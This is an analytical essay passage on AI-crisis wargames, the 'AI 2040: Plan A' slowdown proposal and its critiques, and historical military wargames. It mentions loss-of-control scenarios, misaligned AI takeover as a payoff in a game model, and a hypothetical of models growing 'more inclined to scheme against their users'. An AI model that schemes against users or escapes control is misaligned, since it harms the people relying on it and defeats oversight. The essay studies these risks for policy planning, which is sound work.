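Companies mostly appear in these scenarios as parties the government has to question, help or restrain. RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario instead presents crises from the companies' side. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society groups could do under existing law. It combines observations from five RAND tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review.

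Their proposals differ by type of organisation. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could set up separate risk teams with formal ways to raise an alarm, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A smaller company could begin by naming a responsible executive, listing where it uses AI and making sure a person can override the system in important applications. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions and community organisations could help people through job losses and provide reliable information.

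Some of this would directly help the officials in the other exercises. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to know which machines were in use and whom to contact about them. If companies kept such lists and named someone responsible, the government could start by checking the lists and contacting that person. Insurance and purchasing rules change behaviour more slowly, as contracts come up for renewal, so they could improve a company's habits before an intelligence explosion but would have little effect on its decisions during one.

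Cibralic and colleagues based their conclusions on the games, interviews and literature combined, so their agreement with the literature is not independent evidence from the games. The framework also assumes that companies want to co-operate, but in *Intelligence Rising*, players running American companies often deceived their government, and players often broke agreements they had signed. A company that thinks it is weeks from AGI has more reason than usual to stop its alarm procedures from halting work.

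### Tsunami

The players in these Day After exercises all advise the same President, and nobody plays the rival. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a strategy game about relations between states as they develop and deploy AGI. The game deals with the decisions national leaders make as they bring AGI into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure, a process that the Day After exercises leave out because each is a two-hour discussion of one emergency.

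The difference matters most for a policy such as an approach to Beijing. In Two Moonshots, a player can recommend an understanding with China, and the exercise ends without anyone having to negotiate it. In a game between states, other players can refuse, ask for something in return, or accept and cheat. Domestic choices can also affect later negotiations. If one government automates quickly and grows richer but provokes strikes, while its rival moves slowly and stays calm, each will bring different strengths and fears to a negotiation two years later. A crisis committee that meets for an afternoon never has to deal with the economy its decisions produced.

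A richer game costs more to run, and its designers have to make more assumptions. They must decide how much AGI adds to economic growth or military power, and if the rules make it add a great deal, players will race for it. The two-hour format avoids most of these assumptions because it barely models consequences. A RAND discussion is better for finding out what a government lacks on the first day, while a strategy game is better for studying how rivals might respond to each other over time. Neither can show how large an advantage AGI would give, the question that divided the Two Moonshots players.

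### Workshops in Ottawa and Washington

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the workshop's five scenarios for 2030, which the organisers built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

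| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic disruption, people gradually losing influence | Manage disruption, co-ordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War | International co-operation to reduce the risk of conflict |
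| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International co-operation so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction or loss of power | International co-operation to prevent its development |

The Two Moonshots players debated the danger of China reaching AGI before an American company. In the Hyperpower scenario, any country that alone controls superintelligence is a danger. The workshop's recommendations include safeguards against control by one company faction, one national leader or one state. They also include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Where the leading powers won't co-operate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later.

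The participants discussed these futures without playing opposing sides, so the workshop provides no evidence about whether the United States or China would join. Most of the recommendations also follow closely from scenarios in a background paper that the organisers had sent out beforehand. One that deserves a test in a game is the suggestion to consider rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" between AI powers, which is meant to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. Two teams could agree on such rules at the start of play, and the organisers could then see whether each team recognised the other's sabotage as the limited kind the rules allowed.

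Two weeks later, on 8 April, IST ran its crisis simulation alongside a technology conference in Washington. The scenario began with the ambiguous report of a loss of control at a laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then a possible discovery of AGI by China. Participants played the CIA, the State Department and other American agencies, as well as foreign actors including China. They had to decide which intelligence to believe, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate.

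The sequence combines problems that RAND's scenarios mostly treat separately. An official who has just concluded that a laboratory has lost control of its model would want to stop the work, and news of a Chinese AGI would then be a reason to restart it. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write, though this is one person's impression. IST's account of the day describes what the teams struggled with but not what they decided, so it offers little evidence about whether officials would stop or race.

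### Failures that recur and failures that come from the script

The most persistent weakness is that governments can't judge advanced AI for themselves. Two Moonshots players needed to check a company's claim to have built AGI, and the European officials who faced the FlowGPT cyberattacks had the same problem with that model's developer. The American company wanted support, so it had reason to exaggerate what its system could do, while the European developer stood to lose by being honest about the risks. A government that depends on developers for information can therefore overestimate a system's abilities or underestimate its risks, and it can't correct for both errors by always being a little more sceptical.

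Co-ordination with other countries also failed in different settings. The Societal Warfare players wanted joint procedures with allies for identifying and responding to attackers, and Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. Both problems would arise in a crisis over a rogue system, a rival's breakthrough or a criminal attack, so they are worth working on before anyone knows which crisis will come.

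As with the loss-of-control games, RAND designed most of these exercises, so repeating them does not provide independent confirmation. The Ottawa workshop and the IST simulation had other organisers, so they are useful comparisons, but neither tested whether better information would have improved a government's decisions.

Other results depended on the scenario. Players put disease surveillance first when the crisis was a pandemic and worried about public trust when it was unrest. Their view of China also varied: in Robot Insurgency they came to need its help, in Two Moonshots they were divided between outpacing it and reaching an understanding with it, and in Societal Warfare it was the attacker. In a real intelligence explosion, all three could be true in the same month. A plan for dealing with China should therefore not rest on any one of these exercises, and officials who have played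 only one may have learned habits that would be wrong for the next crisis.

### Who plays China

In the RAND exercises set in the National Security Council, China appears only in the briefing papers, so it can't misunderstand an American message, offer a bargain or respond to a measure that the players thought was defensive. Having someone play China helps, but in Washington that person is usually another American specialist. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* includes a player's description of one such game, in which a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese leaders in a comfortable conference room. Such players may know Chinese policy well, but they have Washington careers, sources and professional arguments, which the players on the American side probably share.

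CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Washington think tank ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. A bipartisan group played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. Its developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to AI-based logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

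The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated first on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for roughly three to five days, and later on logistics software that the Americans had left undefended. CSIS concluded that the agent had shown how effectively AI can imitate Beijing. But a good part of the agent's success came from the scoring rule, and any opponent who understood the rule would concentrate its tokens. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target, an attacker can put six on each of five targets and win all five.

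Red Kraken's training data also overrepresents Chinese operations that were detected, because investigators can document only the ones they discover. The model may be a good opponent for a port authority preparing for familiar methods. It is much less useful for predicting whether China's leaders would accept a pause, because a record of past hacking contains few examples of that kind of decision.

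American players could misjudge that decision in either direction. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. An observer with this view would see an American offer of a pause as a sign of weakness or an attempt to freeze China in second place. In Two Moonshots, the American player who proposes a pause as a concession for the sake of humanity may not expect that reaction.

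*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes years of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. It reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. A scenario in which China appears only as a competitor or attacker leaves these experts out. That could make co-operation look harder than it is, although these experts don't decide what their governments do.

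Allies are similarly missing from the Washington exercises, where they are mostly governments to consult or persuade. When Shamir and colleagues put German, Dutch and French officials in charge, those officials had a national AI company to protect, and they argued over whether to share intelligence only with a small trusted group or more widely, even with potential adversaries. If an American President asked an ally to switch off a dangerous model, that government might have to destroy something it had paid for. Washington players who assume quick agreement would overlook the delay and the possibility that an ally would contact Beijing on its own.

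The closest thing to an exercise from the Chinese side took place in Dalian, in north-eastern China, on 24 August 2026. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council held a tabletop exercise there alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, according to Luo and Miailhe (2026), who are from the council's committees for China and the French Pacific territories. About 40 people from governments, business, universities and think tanks attended, from a dozen member economies, a much broader group than a Washington committee. But officials are unlikely to reveal in front of other delegations how their government would respond to sabotage of its data centres or to an American company's claim to have built AGI.

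In a more informative test, organisers in Beijing and Washington would give groups of former officials in separate rooms the same opening crisis. Each group would write down its move without seeing the other's, and the organisers would then exchange the moves and run another turn. Some of the people who could take part already meet in the unofficial dialogues.

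## Adversarial review of plans on paper

A critic can attack a written plan alone, whereas bringing together two rooms of former officials in Beijing and Washington would take months. The critic describes a world in which governments adopt the plan and asks at each step what everyone affected would do next, looking for missing steps, contradictions, and people who would gain by breaking the rules. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and readers soon attacked it in this way. Several of the weaknesses they found develop over a decade, so a four-hour game would probably have missed them.

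### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo described the method in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. They ask whether anyone can write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing.

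Many proposals fail early. A plan to beat China to AGI has to cover what happens afterward. Turner and Kokotajlo quote the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead: hack China's AI projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth. Retraining displaced workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but an AI that can do all intellectual work can also do many of the jobs they would retrain for. A call for "democratic, multinational" development may have no content until its supporters describe who decides what.

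Laws that make developers pay for harm fail in a different way. In the crisis in *AI 2027*, an American company suspects that its best system is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must choose between continuing, which risks losing control of the system, and stopping, which gives up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it barely affects this choice. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that such a law could be a useful part of a larger package, or matter more in a future where misuse is the main danger.

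The method also changed their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could program better than people. They noticed only when they had to put the scenario's steps in order that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They then added an earlier crash programme to build it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

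Passing this test doesn't make a plan good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps a client reject bad bids but isn't enough to win the contract. They also warn that people overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine. A hypothetical story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of happening as written, even though no single step would seem doubtful to a reader.

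One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so asking what serves their interests can mislead. The method lets writers include such behavior as long as they give the reason for it. But a scenario that depends on a president losing his temper is harder to defend than one that depends on an incentive, so written reviews probably include too few impulsive decisions.

### Plan A, step by step

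The AI Futures Project accepts that superintelligence is coming but thinks people can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing, and the plan delays it to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction. The scenario assumes that American leaders make good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the group thinks they really would.

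*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, describe these main steps:

1. The United States and China declare their computing hardware, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Existing models can keep running.
2. The two governments control the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.
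3. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but keep the weights secret. Both countries raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate.
4. Each side puts its new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them. America builds in Mongolia and China in Canada, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".
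5. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
6. Around 2040, if people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give them final control over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The paper takes seriously a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, but predicts that the halt would collapse within a decade or so. It cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted about thirty years. It favors using the agreement to make progress on alignment over returning to the same race later.

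The timing of the second step still looks difficult. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the scenario's deal begins in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. To have it ready when the deal begins, work must start in 2027 or 2028, before the president who signs the deal takes office. In practice, that work needs money from a government that may not yet want an agreement.

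The hardware may be a smaller obstacle than political support. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Political support is harder to predict. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, and Lawfare interviewed him about why.

### The odds for a covert project

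A covert project is AI development that a government hides from inspectors in breach of an agreement. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the authors' estimate that a competent Chinese project, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment also gives a median, equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The project would then fall behind, because most progress under Plan A comes from adding compute, which can't leak to a secret site the way an algorithm can.

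The scenario gives such a project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would do better not to try. A reply on the authors' behalf in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post puts the chance of secretly reaching the level of top human experts before 2040 at around 10%. The authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and still describe their uncertainty as substantial, so the figure is a judgement supported by a model, with no track record.

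A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China. China could sign an agreement, run a secret project and still benefit if the project failed, because America would have lost time.

Whether that is right depends on what happens when the Americans find out. In an invented example, China's leaders value an open race at 10, because they expect to lose it, an agreement that both sides keep at 50, and a successful secret project at 100. Discovery restarts the race, but China has caught up somewhat by then, so they value that outcome at 30. With a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of discovery, signing and cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. This is much better than refusing to sign, as the reader argued, but worse than signing and complying. If the slowdown had helped China so much that discovery was worth 45, cheating would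 be worth 50.5 and become the best choice.

To deter cheating, the agreement must therefore make success unlikely and also leave a cheater who is caught worse off. Every year of slower American progress makes the second condition harder to meet.

The chance of discovery depends on whether the inspectors' methods can all fail for the same reason. In another invented example, inspectors use chip sales records, satellite images and interviews with engineers, and each method has a 30% chance of detecting a covert project in a given year. If the three methods are independent, the chance that they all miss the project is 0.7³, or about 34%, in one year and about 12% over two years, so the chance of finding it within two years is about 88%.

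Now suppose the project poses as a weather-forecasting centre. This cover story explains the chip orders and electricity use, and most of the engineers believe it. If the story holds, it defeats all three checks together, so they are no better than one, and the chance of finding the project within two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A critic who sees "three layers of verification" in a plan should ask what single deception could defeat them all.

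### A simple model of the race

Game theory makes it easier to see when fear of AI would make governments keep an agreement. In this invented model, both countries face the same payoffs, and each chooses without knowing what the other has done.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A cheats | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

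In this prisoner's dilemma, A gets more by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cheat and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Suppose instead that any cheating creates a probability q that a misaligned AI takes over, an outcome worth zero to everybody. If B complies, cheating is worth 4(1 − q) to A, which is less than the 3 it gets from complying when q is above 25%. If B cheats, the risk exists whatever A does, so A still does better by cheating too, getting 2(1 − q) rather than 1 − q. Governments that put q above 25% will therefore comply only while each believes the other is complying. Verification can sustain that belief, but it can't convince a government that puts q at 5% that cheating is too dangerous.

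A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that fear doesn't solve the problem even then, because governments that consider AI very dangerous will agree on a lower limit, and each can then gain power by going slightly over it. In the model, a small breach of a strict limit might have a q of only 5%, which makes cheating worth 3.8 and brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. The model leaves out reputation and the years over which each side could respond to the other, so it shows which beliefs matter but not what either government would do.

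### What happens if the agreement collapses

The reply that gave a covert project about a 10% chance also gave a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before a covert project could reach that level. By these estimates, the deal is much more likely to collapse than to be cheated on successfully. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains why a collapse could be worse than having no deal.

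Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. The stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take two weeks (25 times faster), and if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day (about 600 times faster). After a collapse, a government could also immediately use all the published algorithms that the agreement had banned as too dangerous.

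These speeds come from applying one rule across a ten-thousandfold change in compute, far beyond anything researchers have observed, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Davidson also points out that the effect matters less to someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. It matters most if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented such an explosion.

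Davidson had raised this problem when he commented on a draft, and mutually assured compute destruction is the paper's answer. If one side breaks the agreement, the other destroys the violator's data centres and stops sending the encrypted messages that the violator's chips need to keep working. For this to work, the honest side has to detect the breach, be able to destroy the hardware, and choose to do so, all perhaps within days. The three independent checks in the detection example would have about a 2% chance of detecting anything in a given week.

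Davidson worries most about whether the honest country would choose to punish a breach. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first under nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it could stop the honest country from punishing the cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. By 2040, America would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost all but the older chips they kept in storage, China would have only a tenth as much as America. A Chinese leader who punished an American breach would therefore weaken China's position in the race that followed. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and would lose its own.

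Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck much of both economies. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one over ten years would be nearly 10%.

He leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later if that proved safer, but destroying existing ones would be very hard. But new algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and systems that improve through software may be harder to monitor. The AI Futures Project considers this version worth working out in detail.

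### Deterrence without an agreement

Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage, each state would rely on its own spies rather than inspectors, and could attack a rival's project by hacking or, in the worst case, by bombing data centres. The proposal doesn't need a treaty, so it could begin sooner than Plan A.

Davidson's questions about detection, capability and choice are harder to answer here. Spies see less than resident auditors, and the target's data centres are on its own territory, perhaps underground. A state that carries out its threat is also attacking a rival's homeland with no agreement to justify it. The proposal is more credible than Plan A in one respect, because a state behind in the race may lose little by sabotaging the leader.

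Both forms of deterrence lack a clear red line. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, contrasts them with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. For AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that a rival had probably started an intelligence explosion. A government might then fail to act on a real danger, or use a doubtful one as an excuse to damage a competitor. The critic imagines China destroying everyone's compute because its own economy depended less on compute than others did.

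### Disagreements that fall short of cheating

The same critic points out that Plan A has elaborate provisions for destroying data centres but almost none for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI systems learn on the job. American regulators think this is too dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy without a better procedure for settling disputes.

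One author replied that they had deliberately left the structure loose, would accept a better proposal, and thought even this arrangement was better than none. That comparison is fair if the deal exists, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that the lack of a procedure could stop governments from signing. Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change.

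China may not want the deal. Under the plan, China is expected to sign because it is losing, but the critic notes that Chinese models are only about eight months behind and that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The author conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't believe that a gap of months could be fatal, though America might then want a deal more.

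The critic also objects to the surveillance. Under Plan A, governments could inspect nearly all AI use at a time when most work and politics depended on AI. At most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide could serve consumers under a full promise not to store their data, while up to 100 billion H100 equivalents could run without any such promise. The author answered that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative they had considered except a complete halt.

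One commenter criticised the plan by describing a rival scenario. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become cleverer, although the usual tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that models may be getting more inclined to scheme against their users. This news takes another month to reach the President, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

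The commenter's story is no more evidence than the original is, but it describes a case the original leaves out. In the original, everyone recognises the breakthrough and argues about it, whereas in the commenter's version each change looks too small to justify a diplomatic fight, so nobody stops any of them. The commenter guessed that such a system would slow progress by no more than a factor of two, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control chip factories, which are physical objects.

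### A treaty to halt development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a full treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. This is closer to Plan S than to Plan A. The researchers concede that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments, though the researchers think it would help them less than the present course would.

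Reviewers can attack a treaty text and a scenario in different ways. Lawyers can look for loopholes in a treaty's definitions and obligations, which Plan A, as a scenario, mostly lacks. But a treaty text doesn't describe how a tired government or an angry industry would behave in the treaty's eighth year. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, nobody has yet published a comparably detailed scenario for any rival plan. Plan A's faults are therefore known partly because it is so detailed, and a shorter plan that has drawn fewer objections isn't necessarily safer.

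The commenter who wrote the Indian scenario proposed a more drastic halt, in which governments also dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so if the halt collapsed, the race would not restart immediately, and there would be no large stock of compute to speed it up. One of Plan A's authors replied with the case of 100,000 hidden chips in 2040. Under Plan A, the chips would give their owner little advantage, because everyone else would also have advanced AI. In a world without advanced AI, they might be enough for a secret project to reach superintelligence first. The commenter answered that chips probably wear out after about five years, and that other countries would notice the factories and robots a secret project needed to turn its AI into power. Finding out how long chips last could settle part of this disagreement, but not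 how likely governments are to keep such a treaty for decades.

### What paper misses and players miss

Written review is better than a wargame at finding problems that build up slowly. Players who meet for an afternoon would probably not notice that ten years of new data centres had made a collapse hundreds of times faster, because their game might cover only a few months. A reader can also multiply the plan's numbers, return to an earlier page and check whether a technology will exist by the date the plan needs it. Many people, including specialists who would never attend the same game, can attack the same text for weeks, and anyone can check their reasoning.

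Turner and Kokotajlo value tabletop exercises because each player pursues the aims of a single role, which makes it harder to ignore a party's incentives for the sake of the story. Players can also genuinely misread each other, whereas the writer of a scenario knows what every party in it knows. A team playing China might mistake a routine American inspection for preparation to seize China's data centres, a reaction that a writer who had planned the inspection might not think of.

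Plan A, like the tabletop game of a US-led pause, assumes that the US government wants a deal. It expects the leading AI companies to oppose the agreement strongly, but does not explore what happens if they succeed.

A live game could test the decision that worries Davidson most. The game would start in 2033, with the agreement in force and a new Chinese leader who had not negotiated it. The Chinese team would receive an ambiguous report that America had secretly begun an intelligence explosion, and would have one hour to decide whether to destroy the American data centres, knowing that China would lose its own as a result. The players would have no real economy at stake, so a decision to destroy the data centres would prove little. But if most groups asked for more time, the plan would need an explanation of why real leaders would act faster.

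## What exercises achieved in war, nuclear, pandemic, cyber and financial planning

None of the plans in the earlier sections has yet been tested by the events it was written for. In other fields, governments have rehearsed a war, an epidemic or a computer break-in and then experienced something similar. Six of these cases are documented well enough to compare what the players found, what decision-makers did about it and what happened next.

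### Sigma: bombing North Vietnam

In early 1964, the government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, who directed policy planning at the State Department, proposed threatening to bomb the North. He argued that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, "has an industrial complex to protect" and would rein in the guerrillas to save it. The Pentagon held two games on the proposal that year, and Harold Ford, a CIA officer, attended the first. His account, *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, which the CIA has since declassified, describes what became of the proposal.

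The first game, Sigma I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April. Most players were officers ranked from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, with intelligence officials spread among the teams. In September, higher-ranking officials played a repeat version, Sigma II-64. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) traces the series from 1962 to 1967. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, and players over the years included National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and the generals Earle Wheeler and Curtis LeMay.

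In the April game, the American team included some firm believers in air power, and it bombed the North heavily. The opposing team accepted the damage and sent more troops south. By the end, the Americans could either widen the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. Ford writes that the September game ended in much the same way and calls the outcome "depressing". The organisers of the April game also warned that the policy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

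LeMay, who commanded the Air Force, accused the organisers of rigging the April game. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. They had a point, because the people playing Hanoi decided for themselves how much bombing Hanoi would bear. But a working group under Robert Johnson of the State Department had reached the same conclusion in March without playing a game. It reasoned that North Vietnam's leaders cared more about controlling the whole country than keeping their factories. Intelligence officers took part in both efforts, so the two conclusions were not fully independent.

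A few weeks after the April game, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was still considering air attacks that a game had just shown to be ineffective. There is no record of an answer. In October Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and Bundy a long memorandum. It set out four options, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or seek a political settlement. Rusk and Bundy dismissed the memorandum as a distraction from the question of how to win. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results of the games went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

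Better circulation might not have helped. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Robert Johnson was assured that people at the highest levels read his study, but that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative". Johnson's own group could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. A President who believed he must not lose South Vietnam therefore learned, at most, that his plan would probably fail, and was not offered a better one.

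Sustained bombing began in early 1965, and ground troops followed. Saigon fell a decade later. The Hoover Institution, which holds archives on the games, credits the players with predicting even the dates on which the bombing would start and the Marines would land at Da Nang. A blogger at A Horse of Peas (2009) argues more cautiously that officials were right to doubt that a game could predict events, but should have used the Sigma games to re-examine their assumptions. They could have done that without trusting the predicted dates. Rostow's plan depended on whether Hanoi valued its factories above its war aims, and officials could have asked their own analysts about that at any time in 1964.

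### Proud Prophet: limited nuclear war

In the early 1980s, some American strategists thought the United States could use a few nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet attack without starting an all-out nuclear war. Others favoured a demonstration strike or an attack on the Soviet leadership. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had written about what planners can learn from games, designed a game to test these ideas.

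He had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise during the Kennedy presidency, but McNamara opposed it. According to War Room, a US Army War College publication, he met Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in November 1981 to discuss a new one. They wanted to test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. Play began at the National War College in Washington on 20 June 1983. Each day, according to a book passage in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, Weinberger picked up a red telephone and talked through the scenarios with the chairman. NATO's nuclear forces took part in only some of the scenarios, and in some the United States struck first.

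Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a wargame in which both sides took care to spare the continental United States and European Russia. The dead still outnumbered those of the Second World War while most of the fighting was "tactical", and neither side would consider surrender. Plans for limited nuclear war assume that leaders stay rational enough to recognise a limited strike as limited, but the players became angry even though they had better information about the damage than real leaders would have. However, the players were in no danger themselves, which could make them either angrier or more reckless than they would be in a war.

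Accounts differ on what Proud Prophet changed. The strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, has argued that the result shocked the Reagan administration into giving up its talk of limited nuclear war and early nuclear use. In his account, the game is one of the most influential ever held, and it worked because the person responsible for the war plans had played them out himself.

Reagan had already said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982, 14 months before the game, which is one reason to be sceptical of the game's influence. The United States also kept options for limited nuclear strikes in its war plans after 1983. There were other reasons for a change of tone in 1983, including public fear of nuclear war and alarm in Moscow.

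Both readings could be partly true, since Weinberger may have lost faith in a plan that his staff left in place. To settle this, a historian would need the relevant plans from before and after June 1983 and a document connecting a change in them to the game. Later events don't show whether a limited nuclear exchange would have escalated as it did in the game, because the Cold War ended without one.

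### Millennium Challenge: the fleet that came back

Millennium Challenge 2002 tested effects-based operations, a way of fighting in which American commanders would use superior sensors and communications to choose targets whose loss would change the enemy's behaviour, instead of wearing down its whole army. US Joint Forces Command, which was developing the concept, also organised the exercise.

The command had held a smaller exercise the year before. According to War on the Rocks, the organisers of that exercise credited the American side with destroying targets whose location its commander never knew, on the assumption that future sensors would have found them. The command told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, complained that this claim was untrue and was promised that the next exercise would be free and honest. Just before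 the next exercise began, General Kernan, the head of the command, said publicly that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

Congress ordered the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, which took more than two years to prepare and cost $250 million. It combined live forces with computer simulations and involved over 13,500 people at 25 locations in July and August 2002, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*.

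Van Riper, who led the opposing side, knew he couldn't match American technology, so he struck first, attacking from commercial ships and using other unconventional means. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that he defeated an American naval battle group in ten minutes. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* puts the American losses at 16 ships.

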